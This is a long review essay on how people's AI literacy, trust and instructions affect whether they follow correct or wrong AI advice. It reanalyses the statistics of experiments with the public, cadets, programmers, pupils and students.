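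Overconfidence can also reduce reliance on AI. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) notes that people who overrate their own ability at a task may use an AI system too little because they think they don't need help. The aircraft results fit this in one respect. People who got none of the practice rounds right changed their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, against 18% for people who got all five right. However, participants had seen their scores, so the high scorers had good reason to be confident. Whether overconfidence raises or lowers reliance depends on whether people overrate the machine or themselves, and the background index cannot distinguish between the two.

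Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes an experiment in which people using ChatGPT overestimated their performance across the board, and those with higher AI literacy did so more. The usual Dunning–Kruger pattern disappeared. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment up to March 2026, argues that a single curve from skill to confidence is the wrong model, because people's output, understanding and confidence can diverge when they use AI.

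Each point on the curve also represents different people. Those with a middling background in 2022 differed from those with none in many ways besides what they knew about AI, and the controls cover only some of these. So the curve doesn't predict what would happen if someone took a course on AI and moved along the index. It also doesn't fit neatly with the finding that people with lower AI literacy are more willing to use AI, since in this experiment those with the least background switched less than those in the middle.

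### Trust in AI and the negative coefficient

The survey also measured trust in AI with seven statements, such as "Artificial intelligence is exciting" and "I find artificial intelligence sinister". Horowitz and Kahn predicted that people with more trust would switch more. Raw switching rates were low among the most distrustful people and rose unevenly with trust. Trust also moderated the effect of the wording. People with below-median trust were about as likely to switch whether the AI was described as extensively tested or still in training, while people above the median switched substantially more often when it was described as well tested.

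In the regressions, though, the AI sentiment score has a negative coefficient, so people with more favourable attitudes to AI switched less. The coefficient is −0.274 in the model with the background index, which means that moving from the most hostile to the most favourable attitude would lower a switch rate of 25% to about 20%. A more realistic difference of one standard deviation would lower it by less than one percentage point. The coefficient is significant at the 5% level only in the model with familiarity, and the paper's text does not discuss the negative sign.

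The simplest explanation, reversed scoring, is unlikely. The trust index averages 16 out of 28, above its midpoint, in a sample where 73% agreed that AI has many beneficial uses, so higher scores probably mean more favourable views. The model differs from the raw chart in two ways that could reverse the sign. First, it holds background constant, and because background is positively correlated with trust, it attributes to background some of the switching that the chart shows as an effect of trust. Second, it fits a straight line to a relationship that the paper describes as non-linear. If switching rises steeply among a few very distrustful people and falls slightly among everyone else, the best straight line slopes down. Either way, the experiment offers little evidence that liking AI makes people with the same background follow it more.

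### Nine countries, one curve

Horowitz and Kahn chose countries that differ in political system, region and investment in AI. The United States, China, South Korea, Australia and the United Kingdom were in the top ten of a Stanford University index of national AI activity. Japan, France and Sweden were in the top twenty, and Russia ranked lower.

The paper gives little information about how reliance differs between these countries. It includes no switch rates by country, only a single curve for all nine. Its models use country fixed effects, which give each country its own baseline switch rate and so remove any difference between, say, Japan and Sweden before estimating the effect of background. This is sensible when the question is about background, because otherwise a country with both middling scores and frequent switching would create a bump in the curve. Such a bump may be part of the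 early peak in the raw chart. The models also assume that the curve has the same shape in every country. With about 1,000 people per country on average, and very few of them at the top of the index, nine separate curves would be too imprecise to test this.

### The West Point comparison

The closest thing to a replication so far is by Kahn and colleagues, who ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. The cadets were in a compulsory international relations course and earned a small bonus towards their grade. The researchers compared them with the 702 people in the 2022 sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

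The cadets had more AI background than the young public, averaging 0.41 against 0.25 on a version of the index that weights its three parts equally. They changed their answers in 14% of rounds with advice, against 23% for the young public. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign that military and AI education improves judgment. They say the cadets start further along the curve, but that the effect of training cannot be proved.

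The fitted curve does not support this reading. With the original weights, the cadets' average would be about 0.39, close to the peak, and the public's would still be 0.25. The curve therefore predicts that cadets switch slightly more than the public, but they switched nine points less. Most of the difference must come from something else. The cadets were much better at the task, with 77% right in practice against the public's 52%, and AI changed rapidly in the three years between the two surveys. The cadets also resisted human advice as firmly as AI advice. On a narrower count, they switched 6.5% of the time after AI advice and 6.1% after human advice, compared with 12.1% and 11.1% for the public. Knowledge of AI can hardly explain why the cadets switched less than the public after human advice.

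The comparison improves on the original in one way, by separating right advice from wrong. It uses only the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could check the answer themselves. The public switched to wrong advice in 9.0% of these rounds and the cadets in 3.9%. These percentages are of all such rounds, including those where the advice was correct. Among rounds with wrong advice, the rates estimated by regression were 18.2% and 8.3%.

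Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 45.1% and 44.4% of rounds. These figures almost certainly include people whose first answer was right and who kept it when the AI agreed. The advice was correct in only about half of the rounds, so otherwise people would have rejected about nine out of ten pieces of correct advice. With only two possible answers, they would have had to start with the wrong answer each of those times, and people don't do that badly on the easier rounds.

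If half of the AI advice was correct, the public switched from right to wrong answers 143 times and from wrong to right about 78 times, so the advice made them less accurate overall. The cadets switched from right to wrong 20 times and from wrong to right about 29 times, a small gain. The wrong-to-right counts are rough estimates because they depend on the exact share of advice that was correct, but they suggest that the cadets were better at telling right advice from wrong, not just less willing to switch.

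AI background did not predict which individuals followed the wrong advice. Its coefficient in the regression was 0.069, with a standard error of 0.116. The regression covers only 870 rounds and has no squared term, so it would largely miss an effect that rises and then falls with AI background. Cadets differed clearly from the other group in overreliance, even with AI background, trust in AI and practice results held constant.

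## Lower AI literacy and greater willingness to use AI

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports seven studies in which people who did worse on a test of AI knowledge were usually more receptive to AI, meaning that they stated a greater willingness to use it or reported using it more. But of 301 people the researchers surveyed on Prolific, 64% expected those who know more about AI to be keener to use it, and 17% expected the opposite. The researchers also surveyed 36 executives at a European insurance company, all of whom would have aimed new AI products at customers with higher AI literacy.

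If people who know less about AI are also more likely to follow its advice, an overreliance rate measured on a panel would understate the rate among the public, because panel members tend to know more about technology. But willingness to use AI is not the same as following its advice. In the aircraft experiment, people with the least AI background changed their answers less often than those with a moderate amount.

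### The seven studies

| Sample | Literacy measure | Receptivity measure | Coefficient | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 countries | AI "talent" index | share agreeing with four positive statements about AI | −8.80 | −.60 |
| 234 undergraduates | 25-item test | use of a chatbot for writing assignments (1–5) | −0.05 | −.23 |
| 401 people on Mechanical Turk | 17-item test | reported use of five kinds of AI tool (1–5) | −0.09 | −.28 |
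| 1,006 US adults, representative quotas | 25-item test | preference for AI over a human, 5 tasks (1–7) | −0.10 | −.32 |
| 1,000 people on Prolific | 17-item test | agreement with the same four statements (1–7) | −0.04 | −.07 |
| 1,099 people on Mechanical Turk | 25-item test | preference for AI over a human, 26 tasks (1–7) | −0.05 | −.19 |
| 1,006 people on Toluna, a consumer panel | 17-item test | preference for AI over a human, 10 tasks (1–7) | −0.12 or +0.08, depending on the task | – |

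(The coefficient is the change in receptivity for each additional correct answer or, for countries, for each unit of the logarithm of the index. The correlations follow from the published test statistics.)

The country analysis combines two existing datasets. In late 2021, Ipsos asked adults in 28 countries whether they agreed with statements such as that AI products make their lives easier. Tortoise Media's talent index counts people with AI-related job titles and adds measures of programming activity and AI coursework. Agreement was about six percentage points lower in countries with twice the talent score. The talent coefficient shrinks from −8.80 to −5.27 after adjusting for the Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and income, so part of the link reflects scepticism in richer countries.

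This is weak evidence about public knowledge, because the index rises with the number of machine-learning engineers, and a country can have many of them while most of its people know little about AI. The receptivity measure is also imprecise, since one of its four statements is a forecast that AI will profoundly change daily life within three to five years. A pattern across 27 countries also may not hold among people within any one of them.

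The other studies tested individuals. The undergraduates took the test, read a report that ChatGPT had written, and said how they would use such a tool for four assignments, including a love poem and a report on the start of the First World War. They answered on a five-point scale from not using it at all, through using it for ideas or a first draft, to submitting its text unchanged. For every 3.6 more test questions students got right (one standard deviation), their answers were about 0.2 points lower. Students with higher test scores were also less likely to say they would use the tool at all. But 42% of the students failed an attention check, and failure was related to test scores. Tully and colleagues kept these students in the analysis, and report that excluding them would not change the significance of the results.

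The representative sample came from Lucid, a survey platform, with quotas for age, gender, ethnicity and region. Participants chose between a human and an AI algorithm for five tasks, such as creating a recipe, designing a business plan and coming up with a funny story. The link between literacy and preference for AI was strongest in this sample, where a literacy score one standard deviation higher (about 4.6 more correct answers) was associated with a preference for AI almost half a point lower on a seven-point scale.

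The link was very weak on Prolific. It was statistically significant (coefficient −0.04, p = .024), but literacy accounted for only about 0.5% of the variation in receptivity, compared with about 10% in the representative sample. The two studies used different tests and different receptivity questions, so the participant panel may not explain the gap. The smaller figure is still the better starting point for estimates about Prolific participants.

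### Magic, awe and the kind of task

Tully and colleagues attribute the link to how AI appears to people who don't know how it works. Someone who sees a program judge whether a joke is funny may conclude that it has a sense of humour, which seems magical and inspires awe. Someone who knows that the program matches patterns in past ratings is less impressed. In the representative sample, people with lower scores agreed more with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry". In a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a link runs through a third variable, seeing AI as magical accounted for between −0.01 and −0.03 of the total −0.10 per correct answer, so most of the link in that sample has some other source.

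Among Prolific participants, the estimated path from literacy to receptivity through seeing AI as magical and then feeling awe was about as large as the total link between literacy and receptivity. People with lower literacy scores also rated AI as less capable of tasks such as driving a car or writing a news article, and they were more afraid of its effect on humanity. Both should make people less willing to use AI, and when Tully and colleagues held them constant, the link between low literacy and receptivity became stronger.

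If seeing AI as magical explains the link, the link should weaken for tasks that don't seem to need human qualities. To test this, the Toluna study used ten pairs of tasks, each pair from one field. In news reporting, for example, the tasks were writing an opinion piece and checking facts and sources. Each participant rated only one kind of task. Each extra correct answer lowered the preference for AI by 0.12 points for tasks that seem to need human qualities and raised it by 0.08 points for the others. The study of 26 tasks on Mechanical Turk found a milder pattern, in which the link faded as tasks seemed to need fewer human qualities.

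The reversal fits the theory, but careless answering could also explain it. At the average score of 10 out of 17, people's preference for AI was 1.17 points higher for the second kind of task than for the first. This gap shrinks by 0.19 points for each question a person gets wrong, so it disappears at a score of about 4, which is roughly what someone guessing among four options would get. Low scorers may include people who hurry through surveys, do badly on the test, and give ratings near the middle of the scale whatever the task. If attentive people lean towards a human for opinion pieces and towards AI for fact-checking, this would produce the same reversal. The Toluna participants had to pass two attention checks before they started, which removes the most careless, but people can pass these and still rush the rest.

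The Prolific results raise a similar doubt, since they could partly reflect a habit of agreeing with questionnaire statements regardless of their content. People with lower scores agreed more that AI makes life easier, that it gives them goosebumps and that it will turn against humans. They gave lower ratings on the capability question, which didn't ask for agreement. But such a habit cannot explain the results of studies in which people chose between a human and an AI.

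Low scorers may instead have answered carefully but had less basis for telling one AI task from another. This would be more relevant to reliance than enthusiasm is, because relying on AI appropriately requires people to recognize when it is likely to be right.

### Which tools people had used

Of the seven studies, only the first Mechanical Turk study asked about past behaviour. Participants reported how often in the previous six months they had used an image generator, a productivity tool, a website design service, a health app and a writing assistant such as ChatGPT, and Tully and colleagues averaged the five answers. Lower AI literacy was still linked to greater use after adjustment for general knowledge, readiness to adopt new technology and other factors. The adjustment for general knowledge matters because general knowledge correlated .51 with AI literacy.

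Inouzhe Valdes (2026), in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, reanalysed the public data and confirmed the overall link, but found that it comes mostly from the four tools that don't produce text. Depending on the tool, 65% to 78% of participants had never used it. The odds of having used one of these tools fell by about a third for each standard deviation increase in literacy. For writing assistants, which two-thirds of participants had used, literacy made no detectable difference after adjustment for age, income, gender, general knowledge and desire for autonomy (p = .387). With the original paper's controls, which include technology readiness but not age or income, the link for writing assistants was negative (p = .010). It is unclear from these data whether people with lower literacy use chatbots more.

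This matters for reliance because many current AI aids are text assistants. False reports of use could also explain part of the pattern. When few people have used a tool, a few false claims make up a large share of its reported users. In Kaye's survey, about 5% of people on Prolific claimed to have used a device that doesn't exist. If people who overclaim also do badly on the literacy test, their answers would create a link between low literacy and AI use that is strongest for the rarest tools. Inouzhe Valdes notes that errors in reported use could bias the results if they are correlated with literacy.

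### Tests with right answers and self-ratings

To make the 25-item test, Tully and colleagues drew up 47 questions from academic work and teaching materials, then cut them to 25 with advice from data scientists, programmers and ChatGPT. The test covers where companies use AI, how it works, good practice and regulation. For the 17-item test, they gave Claude and ChatGPT a published list of 17 AI competencies, asked each model for one multiple-choice question per competency, and kept the better of each pair. The score on both tests is the number of correct answers.

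Of 16 AI-literacy scales that a 2024 review identified, 13 ask people to rate themselves, according to *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026). In *How to Assess AI Literacy*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave 288 teachers and trainee teachers in Taiwan both self-rating items and test questions. One self-rating item was "I can distinguish between AI and non-AI devices", with answers from strongly disagree to strongly agree. One test question asked which of four classroom tasks calls for a high "temperature", a setting that makes a chatbot's output more varied. The correct answer was brainstorming.

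The correlations between the teachers' test scores and self-ratings ranged from .07 to .24. One group of 43 rated themselves highly but did worse on the test, while another group of 59 rated themselves low but scored near average. When Zhang and colleagues analysed teachers with and without previous AI training separately, only the trained teachers included a group that overrated itself, and the overrating was mild.

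Verí pooled three studies of German-speaking adults and found an average correlation of .055 between self-rated AI literacy and test scores, with a range of uncertainty that includes zero. All three studies came from one research programme and used versions of the same self-rating questionnaire. Without the largest study, whose published figures are slightly inconsistent, the average is .11. By contrast, one of the tests in these studies correlated .58 with another test of AI knowledge. Self-ratings therefore predict test performance very poorly.

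The choice of measure can even reverse the apparent relationship between literacy and use, because people who often use AI naturally feel that they understand it. In *Measuring AI Literacy of Future Knowledge Workers* (Hönigsberg, Mallek and colleagues, 2025), 352 master's students at a French business school rated their own experience, knowledge and literacy. Students with more hands-on experience rated their knowledge higher, and those who rated their knowledge higher also rated their literacy higher.

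Some scales count AI use as part of literacy. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, a 2026 reliance experiment with 121 people, averages seven self-ratings into a literacy score, and one of them is how often the person uses generative AI products such as ChatGPT. Frequent use therefore raises the literacy score, whereas in the first Mechanical Turk study it is the outcome that literacy is supposed to predict. An eighth item was dropped because 12% of participants agreed that they were never alert to privacy and security issues, a common result with negatively worded questions.

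### Self-rated literacy and self-assessment

The experiment that Aalto University described, in which people with higher AI literacy overestimated their performance more, also measured literacy by self-rating. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) recruited 274 people in the United States through Prolific to solve 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test, and analysed results from 246. Participants had to consult ChatGPT at least once on each problem. They got 13.0 right on average but thought they had got 16.5 right. A large earlier sample that worked without AI averaged 9.5. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.7, so participants would have done slightly better by accepting all its answers.

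At the end, participants filled in SNAIL, a 31-item scale on which people rate how well they understand AI technically, appraise it critically and apply it in practice.

| Self-rated ability | Correlation with average confidence | Correlation with overestimating one's score | Correlation with actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical understanding | .13 | .21 | −.06 |
| Critical appraisal | .25 | .10 | .06 |
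| Practical application | .24 | .05 | .06 |

Only technical understanding correlated significantly with overestimation, and it accounts for about 4% of the variation. Fernandes and colleagues call the correlations small, yet they describe high scorers as having "more technical knowledge of AI", when the scale measures only how people rate their own understanding. People who tend to rate themselves generously would produce the same correlation even if they knew nothing about AI. Participants also rated their literacy after the task, so a session that felt successful could have raised their ratings of both their literacy and their results. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reprints the abstract of the published version, which adds a second study of 452 people with the same findings.

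The last column of the table, which is more relevant to reliance, shows no detectable relationship between self-rated literacy and how many problems people solved with ChatGPT's help, so people who considered themselves AI-literate were apparently no better at spotting its mistakes. A test of AI knowledge might have given a different result than these self-ratings did.

### From willingness to following advice

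Tully and colleagues asked participants about their preferences, plans or past use of AI, but none of the participants saw AI advice and then decided whether to follow it. A person who prefers a human to write a funny story may still accept an AI's suggestion after seeing it. The student study comes closest to measuring reliance, since its highest answer option was to submit the AI's text unchanged, but the students were only imagining their assignments.

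The results are also mixed for the kinds of task that reliance experiments use. Tasks such as telling aircraft apart or finding the ingredient with the most carbohydrates have right answers and don't seem to need human feelings, so the Toluna study suggests that people with higher literacy would be more willing to use AI for them. The Prolific study suggests the same, because people who scored higher considered AI more capable, and someone who thinks an adviser is capable has a reason to follow it. But Verí describes a knowledge test of 800 adults in Israel in which people who knew more about how to judge AI's claims and about its effects on society trusted generative AI less. Finding out whether any of this changes how often people accept wrong advice would take an experiment that gives them wrong advice.

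The Mechanical Turk and Prolific samples scored higher than the samples they were compared with. On the 25-item test, the second Mechanical Turk sample averaged 18.5 and the representative US sample 13.2, a gap larger than one standard deviation. On the 17-item test, the Prolific sample averaged 12.6 and the Toluna sample 10.0. The Toluna sample was not representative of the public, since its participants were 51 years old on average and 77% were women. Still, the gaps fit the earlier finding that Prolific members know more about online security than the public does.

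Based on the coefficient from the Prolific study, 2.6 extra correct answers would lower receptivity by only 0.1 points on a seven-point scale. Based on the coefficient from the representative sample, the 5.3 extra correct answers on Mechanical Turk would lower the preference for AI by about half a point. Both estimates predict that panel members would be less receptive than the public, but Prolific participants use chatbots far more. Within each sample, people with lower literacy are more receptive, but this pattern is reversed between the panel and the public, so researchers cannot infer panel members' willingness to use AI from their AI literacy.

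## Programmers and school pupils given wrong AI advice

Participants in the studies by Tully and colleagues received no AI advice, so those studies could not show whether people with higher AI literacy are better at rejecting wrong advice. In *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI*, Leffrang, Passlack and colleagues (2025) gave programmers code from an AI assistant that was sometimes faulty. Programmers with higher AI literacy accepted less of the code, especially when it was faulty. This result is a correlation, because the study measured literacy the programmers already had. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) tried to raise literacy by teaching some school pupils how ChatGPT works. These pupils followed wrong suggestions about as often as the others and rejected more of the correct ones.

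### The programming experiment

*Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI*, the study of programmers, is a registered report, which means that a journal reviews and accepts the plan before the researchers collect data. *Business & Information Systems Engineering* (BISE) accepted the plan on 16 January 2025, according to its *Registered Reports* page. The plan called for at least 550 US participants from Prolific, balanced by gender, who said they could program. They would earn £1 for about ten minutes, plus a 10% bonus for each answer that worked.

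Under the protocol, participants' AI literacy was their average score on a scale that Weber and colleagues published in 2023. After filling it in, they did three Python tasks from an undergraduate course. For each task they wrote their own code, saw the code that the AI assistant GitHub Copilot had produced, and could revise theirs. Afterwards they learned what percentage of hidden tests each version had passed. The advice was good on the first task, which was a warm-up. On the second, one group got bad advice and the other got good advice. On the third, everyone got good advice again, so any remaining difference between the groups would come from the earlier bad advice.

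The bad advice contained invented names. In the protocol's example, the task was to remove rows with missing values from a data file. The good code listed five columns to check, such as "Company Name" and "Revenue". The bad code also listed "Location", "Industry" and "Sector", which were not in the file. Participants could see the file's contents, but Copilot had no access to them, so it filled in the most likely column names.

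### Weight of advice for code

Two programs can do the same thing and look quite different, so the protocol adapts the weight of advice to text:

weight of advice = distance between final and initial code ÷ distance between Copilot's code and initial code

(The protocol calls these quantities similarities, but the formula gives zero for unchanged code only if they are distances.) The protocol averages the result over three distances. One counts the single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other, another compares how often each word occurs, and the third compares a language model's representations of the texts' meaning.

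Unlike the numerical version, this measure doesn't capture whether participants moved towards the AI's advice, which matters when the advice is wrong. If a participant's first attempt is 80 edits away from Copilot's code and the final version is 40 edits away from the first attempt, the weight is 0.5, even if those 40 edits fixed the participant's own mistake and had nothing to do with Copilot.

The character measure also counts sensible borrowing as acceptance of bad advice. If someone with a blank first answer copies the bad code in the example and deletes the three invented names, the result is the correct program. Copilot's code is about 164 characters long and the corrected version about 130, so the weight of advice is 130 ÷ 164, or 0.79. A high weight on bad advice therefore isn't necessarily overreliance. The study's robustness checks, which include how well the final code performed,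 are closer to what a user of such a tool would care about.

### What happened when the good advice returned

Leffrang and colleagues based their predictions on correspondence bias, the tendency to explain behaviour by lasting traits and to underrate the situation. A programmer with this bias would conclude from the invented columns that Copilot is bad at programming, while one who knew how such tools work would conclude that it hadn't been given the file. Leffrang and colleagues therefore predicted in their protocol that people with higher AI literacy would take less of the bad advice but more of the good advice that followed, because they would not hold the error against Copilot.

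The first half of the prediction held, but the second apparently did not, since the working paper reports that literate people took less advice "especially while receiving bad advice, but not exclusively". Its abstract also describes the mistrust that comes with literacy as both beneficial and detrimental, whereas the protocol mentioned only the benefit.

The figures for these effects come from *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI*, the AI consulting company OwnYourAI's summary of the paper, so they are less certain than the direction of the results. The sample in the summary is 542 programmers. Bad advice lowered advice-taking by 5.6% on the task where it occurred and by 9.4% on the next task, where the advice was good. Each additional standard deviation of AI literacy was associated with 3.5% less advice-taking. The percentages are presumably percentage points of weight of advice.

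If the figures are right, bad advice did more harm after it was gone than while participants had it. This is plausible because, on the second task, participants had to spot the invented columns themselves and learned from the test results only afterwards that Copilot's code had failed. The effect of literacy is also modest. By this estimate, a panel whose members scored one standard deviation above the public on literacy would take 3.5 points less advice.

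Answers to open questions fit the idea of correspondence bias. OwnYourAI quotes a more AI-literate participant who thought "the AI didn't know the variable names", while less literate ones blamed the AI's "poor habits in learning". But blaming the situation should lead people to forgive an adviser when the situation has changed, and Copilot had no access to the data on the third task either. A programmer who understood the cause of the error therefore had grounds to expect it again.

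### A lesson for Estonian pupils

Puppart and Aru invited 72 Estonian schools in 2024, and ten took part. The 36 pupils whose results they analysed were in their final year, about 18 years old. They randomly assigned pupils to read either a lesson about ChatGPT or a control text. The control text was a short general introduction to what ChatGPT can do. The lesson added to this introduction an explanation of how the model works (it predicts the next piece of text), its limitations, with screenshots of real errors, and advice on using it well. Pupils spent an average of 4.3 minutes on the lesson and 0.9 minutes on the control text.

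The pupils then solved eight maths puzzles from a contest for 7th and 8th graders. Each puzzle came with a screenshot of a real ChatGPT answer, and four of the eight answers were wrong. Puppart and Aru picked wrong answers that looked convincing at first but contained an error that a careful reader could find. Pupils did not answer on their own first. They decided whether to use ChatGPT's answer, and those who declined chose from four other answers.

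| | Lesson (19 pupils) | Control text (17 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | 37 of 76 (48.7%) | 38 of 68 (55.9%) |
| Rejected correct advice | 28 of 76 (36.8%) | 13 of 68 (19.1%) |
| Correct advice followed minus wrong advice followed | 14.5 points | 25.0 points |
| Appropriate reliance | 57.2% | 62.5% |

The lesson raised pupils' rejection rate by about 18 percentage points for correct answers but by only 7 for wrong ones. The difference in underreliance was statistically significant (p = .025), but the difference in overreliance was not. Puppart and Aru report a two-sided p-value for underreliance but a one-sided value, .236, for overreliance. The two-sided value for overreliance would be about .47.

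The lesson had no significant effect on overreliance, but a study of 36 people is too small to rule one out. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the published averages and spreads, runs from 27 points lower in the taught group to 13 points higher. A trial would need about 250 pupils in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of seven points. The estimated increase in underreliance is also imprecise, with an interval from 2 to 33 points.

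Excluding some pupils from the analysis may have helped to produce the pattern. Puppart and Aru dropped five pupils who had spent less than 30 seconds on the lesson, but they could not apply this rule to the control group because its text was so short. Pupils who skim a text probably also tend to accept answers without much thought, so removing them from only one group would raise that group's rejection rate for both correct and wrong advice.

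Scepticism did little for pupils, partly because they usually failed to find the right answer after rejecting a wrong one. They rejected wrong advice 69 times and then chose the right answer 22 times, or 32%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Most pupils who rejected a wrong answer had not solved the puzzle, so they must have rejected it on suspicion or because they saw a flaw without seeing the solution. Suspicion also leads pupils to reject correct answers. Overall, pupils solved 43% of the puzzles, fewer than the 50% they would have solved by accepting everything ChatGPT suggested.

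Decision times suggest the same conclusion. Pupils who took longer over wrong suggestions followed fewer of them (a correlation of −.41), which Puppart and Aru take as a sign that overreliance comes from fast thinking. But pupils who took longer over correct suggestions also rejected more of them (a correlation of .35), so slower pupils may simply have been more reluctant to accept any suggestion.

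It is also unclear how much the lesson taught. Pupils who read it felt better informed than the control group about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not about its limitations (2.95 against 2.77 on a four-point scale). They may already have known about the limitations. Nobody tested their knowledge, and self-ratings of AI literacy predict test scores poorly.

### Lessons that did better

Earlier experiments were more encouraging. In 2021, Chun-Wei Chiang and Ming Yin found that a short text warning people that a model gets worse on unfamiliar data reduced overreliance. Their 2022 paper, *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*, tested tutorials on machine learning. According to the protocol of *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI*, the tutorials helped people rely less on a model when they could outperform it. Puppart and Aru also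 cite a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel, in which a five-minute text on AI reduced both overreliance and underreliance.

These studies used simulated or purpose-built models, and Puppart and Aru suggest that people may trust a familiar product like ChatGPT differently. The content of the teaching may also matter. People warned about unfamiliar data learn when to doubt the advice and can keep following it the rest of the time. Hearing that ChatGPT makes mistakes, even with examples, doesn't help anyone decide whether its answer to a particular puzzle is wrong.

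More time and some practice may also help. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), 76 middle-school pupils who took a two-hour workshop with a practical part then judged a language model's answers to science problems more accurately than 40 pupils who did not take it. Pupils' self-reports did not predict how well they did, so the study recommends measuring behaviour as well. It describes the change as short-term and does not claim lasting expertise.

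### Telling people to be sceptical

Telling people to be careful, as the small print under most chatbots does, may be quicker than teaching them about AI. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested such an instruction on 131 people, 61 of them students in a laboratory and 70 recruited through Prolific. Some participants sorted abstract shapes into two types, using rules they had learned from examples. The others judged whether pictures were photographs or AI-generated. Everyone did 216 trials alone and then another 216 with advice from a simulated AI, at least a day later in the laboratory version.

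The advice was about 90% accurate in the first three blocks of trials. Its accuracy fell to 75%, 60% and 45% in the next three blocks, then returned to 90% for the last three. All participants read that the AI did well at the task but could make errors. Half also read that these errors could be obvious to people, that human intuition was useful for spotting them, and that participants should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

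| | Told to be sceptical | Neutral instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong advice | 44.2% | 46.0% |
| Accepted correct advice | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| Had answered differently alone, switched to wrong advice | 34.3% | 34.8% |
| Had answered differently alone, switched to correct advice | 74.4% | 74.1% |

The instruction hardly changed anything. Peters and Scharlau nevertheless conclude that it made performance worse, based on d′, a measure from signal detection theory of how well someone tells two categories apart, separately from any habit of favouring one of them. A d′ of zero means guessing, and for a person with no such habit a d′ of 2 corresponds to 84% correct. Advice raised d′ by 0.85 in the sceptical group and by 0.89 in the neutral group. At the levels people reached, the gap of 0.04 corresponds to about half a percentage point of accuracy, and the uncertainty ranges of the two figures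 overlap. The difference was clearer on trials with correct advice, where the sceptical group gained slightly less. Of the four experiments (two tasks, each in the laboratory and online), only the laboratory version with shapes showed a benefit.

Participants did notice that the advice got worse. Their reported trust fell during the bad blocks and did not return to its original level when the advice improved, as TRR 318, the research centre behind the study, also reports. Their performance recovered fully, however, which suggests that they kept using the advice as before. The programmers, by contrast, accepted less of the good advice after a single failure. Feedback could explain this difference, since programmers saw that Copilot's code had failed its tests, while the people sorting pictures were told whether they were right only during practice, if at all.

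*Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes experiments in which people judged patterns of dark and light cells with a simulated aid that was wrong about one kind of pattern. In the first phase, people warned about AI errors misjudged 32% of those patterns and unwarned people 35%, compared with 4% for people who worked without AI. In the second phase, warned people misjudged 15% and unwarned people 24%. The warning barely reduced errors at first but seems to have kept people from repeating some of the AI's mistakes later. Peters and Scharlau cite a study in which disclaimers did reduce overreliance, and note that participants saw them throughout the task rather than once at the start.

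### Measured and taught literacy

As in the aircraft experiment, people who know more about AI may differ from others in other ways. They may have more education, program better, or be more likely to read documentation. Any of these could lead them to follow bad advice less often. Suppose that careful people follow 20% of bad advice and careless people 50%, and that knowledge of AI makes no difference. If 60% of the AI-literate group and 30% of the others are careful, the literate group will follow 32% of bad advice and the others 41%. A survey would find a nine-point advantage for the literate group, even though a course on AI would not reduce overreliance.

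Puppart and Aru cite a 2021 study by Jacobs and colleagues, in which clinicians who called themselves "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times more likely to choose the treatment an AI recommended than those who were "extremely familiar". The clinicians were not assigned their level of familiarity, and the more familiar ones may well have also had other training or greater confidence in their own judgment.

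Leffrang and colleagues planned for part of this problem by adjusting their models for programming knowledge, the quality of participants' own code, attitudes to AI, trust, certainty, age and gender, but not for education or carefulness. Adjusting for attitudes and trust is a problem because the questions on them came after the three tasks, when some people had just watched Copilot fail. If more literate people trust the AI less after a failure and therefore take less of its advice, adjusting for trust removes part of the effect the study set out to measure. The protocol also excludes anyone who could not say on which task Copilot had done worst, although people who miss an AI's failure even after seeing its test results are probably among those most likely to overrely on it.

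Random assignment removes the problem of background traits, but the Estonian trial estimates only how four minutes of reading affects pupils who cannot easily check the answers. It doesn't show what effect a computer science degree would have, and the literate programmers may have been cautious because of years of debugging. The effect of teaching also depends on how good the advice is. The protocol describes an experiment by Pinski and colleagues (2023) in which people who read about AI delegated 14.1 percentage points more decisions to it. That AI improved participants' results on average, so delegating more was a good choice, but the same lesson could have done harm if the AI had usually been wrong.

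## Trust and expectations that people bring to the task

Most of the evidence that people who trust AI follow more of its mistakes comes from questionnaires they filled in after using an AI, when its mistakes could already have changed their opinion of it. Where researchers recorded attitudes beforehand, or changed them experimentally, people with favourable expectations took more AI advice, both correct and incorrect, which raises the overreliance rate but lowers the underreliance rate. The clearest evidence of people rejecting wrong advice in particular came from those who did better on a reasoning test, which measures ability rather than attitude.

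### Fourteen Python problems

In *Trust and Reliance on AI in Education*, Pitts, Rani and Mildort (2026) showed 432 undergraduates in computing courses at the University of Florida 14 short pieces of Python code and asked what each would output. A chatbot recommended and explained an answer to each problem. Eight recommendations were correct, and the researchers had prepared the other six to mislead, with logical errors or syntax mistakes. A live language model answered any follow-up questions.

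Students accepted 97.6% of the correct recommendations and 86.0% of the misleading ones, so the underreliance rate was 2.4% and the overreliance rate was 86.0%. Appropriate reliance follows from these two rates and the mix of problems:

appropriate reliance = 8/14 × 97.6% + 6/14 × 14.0% = 55.8% + 6.0% = 61.8%

A student who accepted everything would have scored 8/14, or 57.1%, so the students' own judgment added less than five points. Students did not answer on their own first, so the 86.0% includes any wrong answers they would have given without the chatbot.

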